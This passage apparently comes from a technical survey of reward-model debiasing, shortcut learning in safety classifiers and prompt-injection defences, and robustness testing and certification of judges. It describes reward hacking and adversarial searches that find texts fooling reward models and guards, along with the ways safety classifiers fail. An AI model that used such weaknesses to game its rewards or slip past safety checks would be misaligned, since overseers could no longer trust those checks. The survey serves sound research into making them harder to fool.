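HARVE needs examples of each hack. *BiasReducer* (September 2026) instead prepares edits for seven attributes in advance: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. It trains a variant of the sparse autoencoder in which each attribute has its own feature. The training signal comes from measurements such as word counts and, for most attributes, from rewrites that increase or decrease the attribute. The edit for one attribute is

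w_new = w − λ (w · C / C · C) C

where C is the covariance between the hidden state and that attribute's feature. This is HARVE's formula for a single direction, with λ as the strength. The method picks the λ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out ordinary comparisons by more than 2 points.

For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the reward varies with them and by how much their edits would change the scores. It then combines up to four of the top-ranked edits. This step uses answers and scores but no preference labels. With 100 pairs, the top choice matched the choice from the full dataset 89% of the time.

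Using the autoencoder's decoder vector for an attribute instead of C raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points on average, compared with 6 to 16 points for C. A feature that detects an attribute therefore doesn't necessarily give a good direction for removing it.

The table gives average accuracy over five reward models. One retraining method augments ordinary preference data, and the other adds pairs that differ in the named attributes.

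| Benchmark | Original | Retrained, augmented data | Retrained, attribute pairs | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5 | 56.8 | 54.5 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 37.0 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 70.5 | 73.9 |

The first two benchmarks favour any edit that weakens a preference for elaborate style. Arena-StyleConflict consists of 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, so a model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. On JudgeBiasBench, augmented data beat BiasReducer for two of the five models.

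Such benchmarks can be misleading. A single edit to the reward model GRM-8B at a strength of 1 raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs by 22.8 points, compared with 9.2 at the strength the method chose. But the stronger edit presumably broke the 2-point limit and so would have made the model worse on ordinary comparisons.

### Overriding neurons during scoring

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, hold certain neurons at constant values instead of changing the reward model's weights. They measured five surface features on 500 RewardBench examples: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the prompt. For each feature, they found the neurons whose activations correlated with it most strongly, in either direction. When the reward model scores an answer, they set each of these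 neurons to its median value across the 500 examples. Each neuron then has the same value for both answers in a pair, so it no longer contributes directly to the difference in reward.

The intervention changed 1.7% of the neurons in the reward model GRM-Gemma2-2B and 0.085% of those in FsfairX. Most of the neurons linked to surface features were in early layers, which a head edit can't change. But the team selected these neurons by correlation, which doesn't establish that the reward depends on them.

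The table compares the intervention on FsfairX with two corrections for length. One subtracts a fixed penalty per character. The other, a calibration method by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. In RM-Bench's easy pairs, the correct answer has the more elaborate style.

| Correction to FsfairX | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 49.8 |
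| Length penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 |
| Calibration | 59.6 | 80.1 |
| Neurons at their medians | 89.0 | 49.0 |

After calibration, the model favoured plain answers instead of elaborate ones, while its average over all of RM-Bench stayed at 71.3. The neuron intervention avoided this trade-off mainly because it changed very little. On GRM-Gemma2-2B, where it fixed many more neurons, accuracy rose by 1.9 points on hard pairs and fell by 0.5 on easy ones.

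### When one bias replaces another

After one bias is corrected, the policy can still exploit the others. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that the correction can even push the policy towards them, because unwanted features are correlated. For example, a length penalty also discourages caveats, because they add words, and Fein and colleagues had already found that reward models prefer confident wrong answers to hedged ones. Length is also linked to sycophancy. In 14,375 answers by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter.

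In the main experiment, the team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model, subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens. They ran four random seeds at each setting, then asked the policies trivia questions and how sure they were of their answers.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
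| Trivia accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |

The penalty shortened the answers. But at λ = 8, the policy got far more trivia questions wrong, while its stated confidence rose slightly. Training without the penalty had neither effect. Checking only multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the problem. Sycophancy didn't change significantly.

The paper interprets this as optimisation moving from length to confidence. But from λ = 0 to λ = 8, accuracy fell by 15 points, while confidence rose by only 4. The team did not measure whether the penalised policies refused more questions, which could explain part of the fall in accuracy. It also did not check whether the reward model favoured stated confidence more strongly in the trained policies' answers. The 95% interval for trivia accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, so the size of the loss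 is uncertain. The experiment does show that a length penalty can do damage that the usual checks miss.

A second experiment re-tested two published corrections for length on five reward models. Each reward model chose the best of 64 answers that a small Llama model had written to the same prompt. One correction was Huang and colleagues' calibration. The other, by Fein and colleagues, removes a length direction v from the final hidden state. Since

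w · (h − (v · h) v) = (w − (w · v) v) · h

this is the same as a HARVE edit with one direction and a strength of 1.

Across all answers, the calibration cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. One Skywork model's correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23, so the model now favoured short answers. Best-of-n selection only compares answers to the same prompt, so only the correlation within prompts matters for it. The share of school mathematics problems on which one model chose a correct answer fell from 71.5% to 67.9% after calibration.

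Removing the length direction worked better. On general requests, it brought the correlation with length within prompts closer to zero for all five models. After adjustment for length, the answers chosen by four of the edited models won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons with the original model's choices, but the fifth model's answers won only 46.2%. This is modest support for head edits, and the team did not measure whether confidence or sycophancy changed.

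### Why a fixed test set can't settle the question

*Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that no score on a fixed test set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the test set includes the true quality of every answer. The proof uses a simple model of training. Suppose each answer has three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality, and the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. If the reward is c · y for an answer with features y, training with a KL penalty of strength β moves the average answer to

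Σc / β

The original reward model weights all three features equally, so c = (1, 1, 1). The correction removes length, which gives c = (0, 1, 1). This changes the trained policy's average confidence by −Σ₁₂/β and its average quality by −Σ₁₃/β, where Σ₁₂ and Σ₁₃ are the covariances of length with confidence and with quality.

In an invented example with β = 1, Σ₁₂ = −0.5 and Σ₁₃ = 0.2, the starting policy's longer answers are less confident and slightly better. The correction then raises confidence by 0.5 and lowers quality by 0.2. If both signs were reversed, confidence would fall and quality would rise. The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in both cases, so every test score is too.

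The result depends on the test answers coming from somewhere other than the starting policy. If they come from that policy, developers can estimate the outcome of training by giving more weight to the answers it would favour. The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy writes answers that the starting policy almost never wrote, which is when reward hacking is most likely.

The paper's definition of substitution counts any change in another unwanted feature, even a decrease. In the proof's example, the second unwanted feature does decrease. Reversing the sign of one covariance would make it increase, so the decrease doesn't affect the conclusion about test sets.

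### Policies trained on corrected rewards

Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against a HARVE-edited reward model. *BiasReducer* reports such a test of its own edits, comparing a policy trained against the original RM-Mistral with one trained against the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the two policies' answers to 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Too wordy (%) | Sycophantic (%) |
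|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66 | 6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70 | 11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55 | 3 |

The drop in wordiness is fairly convincing because it appears in both policies. The differences in sycophancy amount to four answers for Qwen and eight for Llama. Claude also judged whether answers were more confident than their evidence allowed, the side effect one would expect from the length-penalty experiment, but the paper doesn't report the results.

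Shinoda and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B directly on those pairs. Intervening on neurons in the reward models raised the trained models' length-adjusted win rates by 0.4 to 4.4 points. One of the reward models, FsfairX, picked the longer answer about 63% of the time with or without the intervention, so reduced length bias can't explain the gains in the models trained on its picks.

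The results also show one bias slightly replacing another. When GRM-Gemma2-2B labelled the data, both length corrections shortened Gemma's answers but raised the average number of exclamation marks per answer from 0.50 to more than 0.60. This didn't happen when FsfairX labelled the data.

*Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 papers on correcting such biases. For five, either the paper's own results or the re-test showed that quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 found that trained policies or selected answers improved, but did not measure enough other unwanted features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not measure quality after optimisation.

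### Checks before reusing a corrected model

Most of these checks follow the recommendations in *Reward Bias Substitution*:

1. **Compare the spread of scores before and after.** In the two-dimensional example, the reward head shrinks from length 5 to length 3. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling the KL penalty. A policy may then look less biased only because it has moved less. Rescaling the scores to their old standard deviation removes this effect.
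2. **Test pairs in which the better answer has the feature.** Benchmarks made up only of the opposite case reward overcorrection.
3. **Measure the remaining bias among answers to the same prompt.** A correlation over all prompts together can vanish while the one that affects training grows.
4. **Optimise against both versions of the reward model.** Best-of-n selection or a short training run is enough to start with. Starting policies from at least two model families are preferable, because the same correction can help one and harm another.
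5. **Measure quality and other unwanted features in the resulting answers.** The features should include at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and the judge of quality should be independent of the reward model. A clean result covers only the features on the list.
6. **If quality falls, try weaker corrections.** If a partial correction improves quality, the full one was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried real information about quality, and rescaling the edit won't recover it.

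## Finding the shortcuts a safety classifier relies on

A safety classifier that relies on a shortcut, such as the vocabulary, format or source of the harmful texts in its training data, can still do well on a test set drawn from the same data. Researchers expose the shortcut by building test data in which it no longer predicts the label and measuring how far accuracy falls.

### Words that go with a label

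Single words are the easiest shortcut to look for, because an inspector can count them without running the classifier. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, scored the words in the training data of WildGuard, a guard with 7 billion parameters. The score of word w for label y is its local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log [p(y | w) / p(y)]

The logarithm measures how much the word raises the probability of the label, and the first factor gives common words more weight. Suppose half of all prompts are harmful. A word that appears in 2% of prompts, 80% of them harmful, scores 0.016 × 0.47 = 0.0075. A word that appears in 0.1% of prompts, all of them harmful, scores 0.0007. The first word predicts the label less reliably, but it appears far more often in the guard's training data.

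The team combined random selections of the 100 words most associated with the harmful label into meaningless prompts. WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, generally flagged more of these prompts as the number of words grew, which did not happen with prompts made of random vocabulary. Real prompts don't resemble lists of alarming words, so the team also looked at six public test sets. The table gives the share of words in each set's harmless prompts that come from the two word lists, and WildGuard's precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

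| Dataset | Words from the "safe" list (%) | Words from the "harmful" list (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training data | 33.0 | 16.5 | – |
| XSTest | 29.4 | 13.2 | 98.4 |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5 | 27.6 | 92.6 |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7 | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3 | 26.3 | 58.2 |
| ToxicChat | 10.7 | 23.8 | 57.4 |
| OR-Bench | 14.6 | 29.8 | 39.9 |

Precision is highest on XSTest, where the harmless prompts look most like those in the training data. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that a shift in vocabulary causes wrongful rejections. The other datasets fit this less well, since JailbreakBench is further from the training vocabulary than OR-Bench but has much better precision. Precision also depends on what share of a dataset's prompts are harmful. On XSTest, harmful and harmless prompts draw on the two lists in similar proportions, yet WildGuard caught 91.5%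 of the harmful ones, which it could not have done by only counting these words.

Changing one thing at a time in a harmless text gives cleaner evidence. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, did this for defences against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a message or document try to redirect a model. They gave a Llama 3 model two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. Before defensive training, the model refused to answer 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. After training with one common method, it refused 6% of the first and 90% of the second. The model had apparently learned to treat text late in a prompt as suspect.

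Adding words common in attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%, while control words of similar length and type did not. The position results come from defences trained into a policy rather than separate classifiers, but both are trained on the same kind of labelled data.

### Holding out whole datasets

Word lists miss other signs of where a text came from, such as email headers or a template. Suppose a developer combines 1,000 harmful requests from one dataset with 1,000 harmless business emails from another, and sets aside a random fifth for testing. A classifier that has only learned to recognise emails gets all 400 test texts right. On a third dataset of 500 harmful and 500 harmless emails, it labels every email harmless and scores 50%, which is chance.

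Many training collections look like this. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 public datasets with 105,000 texts to train detectors of harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Merging two similar datasets left 17, of which six were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. The detectors were linear probes on a language model's activations. Fomin first tested them in the usual way, on random samples, and then trained them on all but one dataset and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset.

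| Language model | AUC, random samples | AUC, whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Accuracy with Llama fell from 99.2% to 82.6% on a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. All of the emails were harmless, so the probe flagged about one in six by mistake. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on another dataset, half of which was malicious, and hardly changed on a third dataset.

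A separate classifier could tell which of the 18 datasets a text came from 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% by guessing. That makes the shortcut available to the probe but doesn't prove that the probe uses it. To look for direct signs, Fomin trained a second probe on sparse autoencoder features and computed how much of each feature's weight survives when a dataset is missing:

retention of feature j = smallest value, over datasets i, of (weight of j without dataset i) / (weight of j with all datasets)

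If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe and 0.1 after a certain dataset is removed, its retention is 0.05 and its usefulness came from that dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5. The count depends heavily on the cutoff, with 7 features below 0.3 and 28 below 0.7.

I would not attribute the whole drop in AUC to shortcuts. A held-out dataset may contain a kind of attack that appears nowhere else, and a classifier that used no shortcuts would also do worse on it. The AUC also pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may not match. Whatever the cause, the held-out AUC is still the more realistic figure for someone deciding whether to deploy a detector.

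### Comparing a probe with a word count

An inspector can compare a probe or a sparse autoencoder feature with a simple text classifier that sees only surface cues. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on seven language models with naive Bayes, a statistical classifier given only counts of words and short phrases. The probes scored above 98% on new texts from the datasets used to train them. Naive Bayes scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

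Matching scores don't show whether the two use the same cues, so the team tested the probes in other ways. One Llama-3.1-8B probe was trained on a set of harmless instructions and a set of harmful questions. Its accuracy fell from 99.5% to 41.7% and 29.0% on two unseen collections of harmful requests.

In the most informative test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request with something innocent but kept the grammar, so a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. A Llama probe that had been 99.5% accurate on the original data classified only 20.6% of the harmless versions correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. Its accuracy rose to 96.0% when GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests, which shows that the probe was responding largely to phrasing.

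When asked whether a text was harmful, the same language models were right at least 96.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. But they asked the models only about the original datasets. Comparing the models and probes fairly would require asking the models about the bread-making versions too.

Word counts are useful for checking benchmarks too. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) examined seven public benchmarks for detecting whether a case breaks a written rule. On four of them, including one labeled by human experts, a word-count model that wasn't given the rule reached an AUC of about 0.9 or more, and the team's own probe did not clearly improve on it. A high score on such a benchmark doesn't show that a detector applies the rule.

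### Same topic, different answer

XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, is the usual test of whether a classifier relies too much on vocabulary. Newer classifiers do fairly well on it. The guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flags 4% of the prompts, while Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80%.

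A classifier can pass XSTest and still fail to tell harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, collected 450 pairs of requests, one harmful and one legitimate, on the same subject, such as spreading malware and analysing it after an attack. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each by hand. Probes on five language models, trained on ordinary harmful and harmless data, had AUCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on the usual kind of test, but 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs. The probes blocked few XSTest prompts, but on the pairs, with their original thresholds, they blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless requests while catching at least 94% of the harmful ones.

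The probes scored the harmful request above its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, but this doesn't make them usable as filters, because the score mostly measures how dangerous the topic is. If, hypothetically, the harmful and harmless malware requests scored 9 and 8, and the harmful and harmless fraud requests scored 5 and 4, both pairs would be in the right order. But any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request would also block the harmless malware request. Classifiers based on word counts also lost accuracy on these pairs, so the problem isn't specific to activations.

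Sadhu and colleagues apply the same idea to written rules by pairing each of two rules with each of two cases. In a made-up example, one rule requires a company to delete records within 90 days, and the other requires it to keep them for a year.

| | Deleted after 60 days | Kept for 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Delete within 90 days | Complies | Violates |
| Keep for at least a year | Violates | Complies |

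A detector that reads only the case or only the rule gets half of these right. None of the fast detectors the team tried could reliably combine the two, but step-by-step reasoning could. One guard that takes the rule as input pointed to the right clause 91% to 95% of the time, but hardly changed its verdict when the team replaced that clause with a permissive one. Citing the correct rule is therefore poor evidence that a guard applied it. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard fail because they never receive the rule.

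### Letting a program propose the shortcuts

In all these tests a person had to suspect the shortcut first. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The program runs every pattern on the training data and keeps those that go with a label more often than chance would explain. Each must pass again on data held back for the purpose.
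3. It checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often on texts that have the pattern but a different true label.
4. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of some texts while keeping their meaning, and a second model checks the result. A pattern counts as a shortcut only if the edit lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label.

The fourth step tests whether the classifier uses a correlation found in the data. On a standard task about whether one sentence follows from another, the program found ten patterns. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, relied on nine of them, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of one label by ten, but neither model relied on it. On reviews labelled positive or negative, 13 patterns reached the causal tests and none passed. This is the right result because words of praise are part of what makes a review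 positive.

The task closest to safety filtering was detecting toxic comments on news sites. Six of the ten patterns found in this task involved names of demographic groups, which BERT had learned to associate with toxicity. Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to build a balanced dataset, then retrained only BERT's last layer on it. The lowest accuracy among 16 groups defined by identity and label rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study that used hand-labelled groups had reached a lowest group accuracy of 70.1%.

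A simpler search based on single words, with the same statistical checks, reached 68.2%. With a different retraining method, single-word statistics did better than UNMASK's patterns (69.3% against 66.0%), so UNMASK's advantage depends on how the developer retrains the classifier. UNMASK also can't find shortcuts that a simple line of code can't express, such as a style or a topic. Nobody seems to have run the full procedure on a guard built from a large language model.

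### Masking components inside a guard

Far less has been published on the internals of safety classifiers than on those of reward models. Most work in this area, including Fomin's and Schwarz's, examines a general language model's activations. *NExT-Guard* uses features from inside a guard, but to detect unsafe text rather than to find out what the guard gets wrong. Only *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) appears to locate a shortcut inside guards and remove it.

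Some guards give too much weight to the form of an answer and too little to its content. In two widely used training sets, one form of answer to harmful prompts was almost always labeled harmless. Two guards trained on data with more varied harmless answers showed little of this defect, which suggests that the training data causes it, though those guards also differ in other ways.

To find the components responsible, Feng and colleagues adapted a method from *SafeSeek* (2026), which had used it on policies. They freeze the guard's weights and give each attention head and each MLP neuron a switch that is either on or off. Training adjusts only the switches, to minimise

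10 · (errors of the kept part) + 1 · (errors of the removed part) + 10 · (share of components removed)

The kept part has to reproduce the guard's normal verdicts on 150 ordinary examples. The removed part, running without the kept components, has to reproduce the guard's mistakes on 300 examples of the defect. The last term keeps the removed part small. Afterwards the team permanently sets the removed components to zero, so the repaired guard needs no extra computation. The masks removed 0.7% to 8.6% of the components, depending on the guard.

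| Average over seven guards (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failures due to the defect, WildGuardTest | 16.4 | 3.4 |
| Failures due to the defect, Aegis2 | 20.4 | 4.1 |
| Harmful answers caught, WildGuardTest | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| F1, WildGuardTest | 75.3 | 75.0 |
| F1, Aegis2 | 76.7 | 79.2 |

The masks also worked on variants of the defect that were not in their training examples. Five of the guards output a separate label for whether an answer has the form in question, and masking barely lowered their average F1 on that label, from 87.1 to 86.6. So the shortcut and the legitimate ability to recognise that form depend partly on different components.

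Average F1 does not show the full downside. On WildGuardTest, the guards caught more harmful answers while F1 stayed level, so false alarms must also have increased. The published figures imply that they rose for all seven guards, from an average of about 52 to 81 among 1,406 harmless answers. For the smallest Llama Guard, false alarms roughly doubled, from 79 to 168.

The training objective may explain this, because every mistake the removed part has to reproduce is a "harmless" verdict. The method could therefore select components that push the guard toward that verdict on any text, and some of the improvement may come from guards becoming stricter in general. Comparing each masked guard with the original, with thresholds set so that both give the same number of false alarms, would show how much.

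### Why removing a shortcut isn't enough

Words that mislead a guard on some texts help it on others. Tasawong and colleagues estimated the effect of vocabulary alone by shuffling a prompt's words, which destroys most of the meaning, and subtracted it from WildGuard's score:

corrected score = f(prompt) − α · λ · f(shuffled prompt)

Here α is the strength of the correction, and λ depends on how many of the prompt's words are on the list being corrected for. At full strength, correcting for the harmful list raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall, the share of harmful prompts caught, from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for the safe list raised recall to 95.0% and lowered precision to 65.1%. F1 never rose by more than 1.2 points. The team concludes that weakening a shortcut does not teach a guard to recognise intent, and that the problem has to be fixed during training.

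Fomin's results agree. Deleting the 14 shortcut features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the source dataset lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset evidently also helps identify an attack. The best of seven standard remedies gained 0.7 points.

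One change to training is to make the guard account for the whole text. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, hide parts of a text and have a language model fill them in, once on the assumption that the text is safe and once that it is unsafe. The score is

log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

Their guard had a higher average F1 on seven unfamiliar benchmarks than guards built on stronger language models, and it raised fewer false alarms on harmless prompts with suspicious wording. But part of its training still rewards any difference between the two probabilities, and a few telltale words can produce most of that difference.

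Better-chosen training examples may matter more than the form of the classifier. Probes that Schwarz trained directly on the same-topic pairs distinguished harmful from legitimate requests on all three language models tested. The activations already contained the information needed to do this, but a probe could separate the broad training data without using it.

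## Measuring and certifying robustness

A judge can score well on a test set and still give the wrong verdict on a slightly different text. Developers have three ways to check for this. They can make changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording, and count how often the verdict changes, which gives an average error rate. They can run a program that searches for texts the judge gets wrong, which shows how hard errors are to find, then train the judge on those texts and search again. Or they can prove that the judge makes no mistakes within a precisely defined set of inputs. Only a proof rules out errors, and so far proofs cover very little of what people might write.

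### Stability under rewording

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations to the pairs of answers in RewardBench. Some follow a fixed template and keep the meaning exactly, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text. Others imitate everyday noise, including paraphrases, typos and speech recognition errors. The rest are specific to one subject, such as renaming the variables in a program. Most transformations change both answers in the same way, so any loss of style affects both and the better answer should still score higher.

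All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy when the test pairs were transformed, and some transformations pushed models below chance. Among the seven models with a scoring head, the one most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate on 18 of the 28 transformations.

In RewardBench's mathematics set, every correct answer gives its result in a LaTeX box, and every wrong answer gives it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from over 95% to 73% in one case. Part of the original score therefore came from relying on format, a shortcut like those that held-out datasets expose in safety classifiers.

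To make a reward model more stable, Wu and colleagues trained it to give an answer y and its paraphrase ỹ similar scores. For each answer with a human rating s, training minimises

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

They set α = 10, so scores of 4.0 for an answer and 3.5 for its paraphrase add 2.5 to the loss. The table gives accuracy before and after the transformations.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary training, original pairs | Ordinary training, transformed | Consistency training, original pairs | Consistency training, transformed |
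|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat, hard pairs | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Consistency training made the drops in accuracy smaller in every category, partly because the consistent model's accuracy started lower. On safety, the consistent model was less accurate even on the transformed pairs, perhaps because the training data had no examples specifically about safety.

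After training on paraphrases, the drop caused by paraphrasing barely shrank on hard chat pairs, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, and grew on reasoning, from 4.9 to 5.5. Most of the improvement was on other transformations, which Wu and colleagues regard as a sign that the training generalises. The training may have made scores less sensitive to small changes in general without teaching the model to recognise equivalent texts.

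The consistent model was also more useful for choosing answers. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, or picked answers for fine-tuning a policy, Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the consistent model's results better in up to 59% of cases. The same Llama model had also generated the training paraphrases, so an independent judge would have been better.

### Searching for a judge's errors

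Wu and colleagues chose their transformations without searching for any model's weak points, whereas training a policy in effect does search for them, because it reinforces whatever raises the score. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested reward models with a similar search. They took 100 prompts on which every model ranked the answers correctly. A program then made small edits to each rejected answer, kept the highest-scoring versions and repeated this for up to 512 steps. The table shows how often the rejected answer ended up scoring higher than the good one.

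| Training of the reward model | Typos and moved words (%) | Token swaps guided by gradients (%) | Plausible word substitutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 |
| With paraphrases | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 |
| Four kinds of adversarial training | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 |

Paraphrase training barely helped here, although it had helped on *reWordBench*. *reWordBench* tries one version of each change, while this search can score more than 130,000 variants of one answer, so it can find errors too rare to affect an average.

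The success rates do not show all of the progress. With typos and moved words, the combined training raised the average number of search steps from 98 to 276, counting each failed search as 512. The results also depend on bad answers staying bad after they are edited. That is a reasonable assumption for typos, but a word substitution could occasionally correct a mistake.

Protection against one kind of change often doesn't carry over to another. Adding an unrelated sentence to a good answer raised the score the ordinary model gave it in 2.3% of cases. Training on such additions cut this rate to 0.03%, but the standard method of training on small shifts in the token embeddings only cut it to 2.0%.

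### Adding the errors to the training data

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, turned the search into a repair loop:

1. A separate policy learns to write answers that the reward model scores above average but a second reward model scores very low.
2. A filter keeps the answers on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary answers.
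3. The team pairs each one with an ordinary answer that scored above average, and labels the ordinary answer as better.
4. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, retrain the reward model from scratch and repeat the search.

After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Nobody labels the new pairs by hand, so the loop depends on disagreement indicating low quality. In a test with a "gold" reward model, like the one Gao and colleagues used, disagreement barely correlated with quality on ordinary answers (−0.05) but correlated strongly and negatively with it on answers from the search (−0.70). This supports using disagreement to find errors, but not penalising it throughout a policy's training.

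The team also ran the search on three public reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters. Human annotators checked about 50 pairs of answers per model and agreed that the highly scored answer was worse in 79% to 100% of them, depending on the model. Some of the highly scored answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. For one reward model, people confirmed 83% of the errors but Llama 405B confirmed only 24%, so checking with Llama alone would have missed most of them.

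Policies trained on the repaired reward models hacked less. They improved on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary reward models. Their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the repair mainly delays the decline. It also triples the computation, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours in these experiments. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, possibly because the pairs were too alike. The loop can't find errors that both reward models share.

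In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use the reward model to guide a search for answers that it scores wrongly. To find good answers with undeserved low scores, they generate text from a policy trained on good answers and use the reward model to steer each choice of token towards a low score. They also find bad answers with high scores, by using a policy trained on reversed preferences and steering towards a high score.

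Adding these errors increased the training data by 10%. The new reward model handled padding, repetition and misspelling better on average, but capital letters slightly worse. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Both drops are within the sampling error for 512 test pairs. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that the result is robust to every rewording, and suggest that guarantees would have to come from the space of hidden states.

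Tamber and colleagues also trained policies on the hardened reward models and on ordinary ones. Gemini 3 Flash preferred the answers of the policies trained on the hardened models in about 46% of comparisons, and those of the other policies in 39% to 43%. The policies trained on the hardened models also stayed closer to the starting policy. This is consistent with less reward hacking, but the team had no gold score to measure it directly.

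### Proving that a region contains no errors

A failed search may only mean that the search was too weak. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, instead try to prove that a safety classifier flags everything in a given region of its hidden states. Their classifiers compute

P(harmful) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

where h is the final hidden state. The region is a box, which sets a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i for each entry of h. Since w · h is a sum with one term per entry, the lowest score is at the corner where every term is as small as possible:

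z_min = Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b

The score is lowest at the corner of the box where each entry with a positive weight takes its lower limit and each entry with a negative weight takes its upper limit. The sigmoid always rises with its input, so if the score at this corner is above the threshold, the score is above it everywhere in the box.

Suppose h has two entries, the weights are (2, −1) and the bias is −0.5. The first entry runs from 1 to 2 and the second from −1 to 1. The lowest score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a probability of 62%, so at a threshold of 50% the classifier flags every point in the box. If the second entry can go up to 2, the lowest score is −0.5, the probability is 38% and the certification fails.

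Kezins and colleagues trained classifiers based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew boxes around the hidden states of 10,000 harmful texts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written hate speech, after rotating the axes to make the boxes fit more tightly. They tried one box around all the texts and several smaller boxes around clusters.

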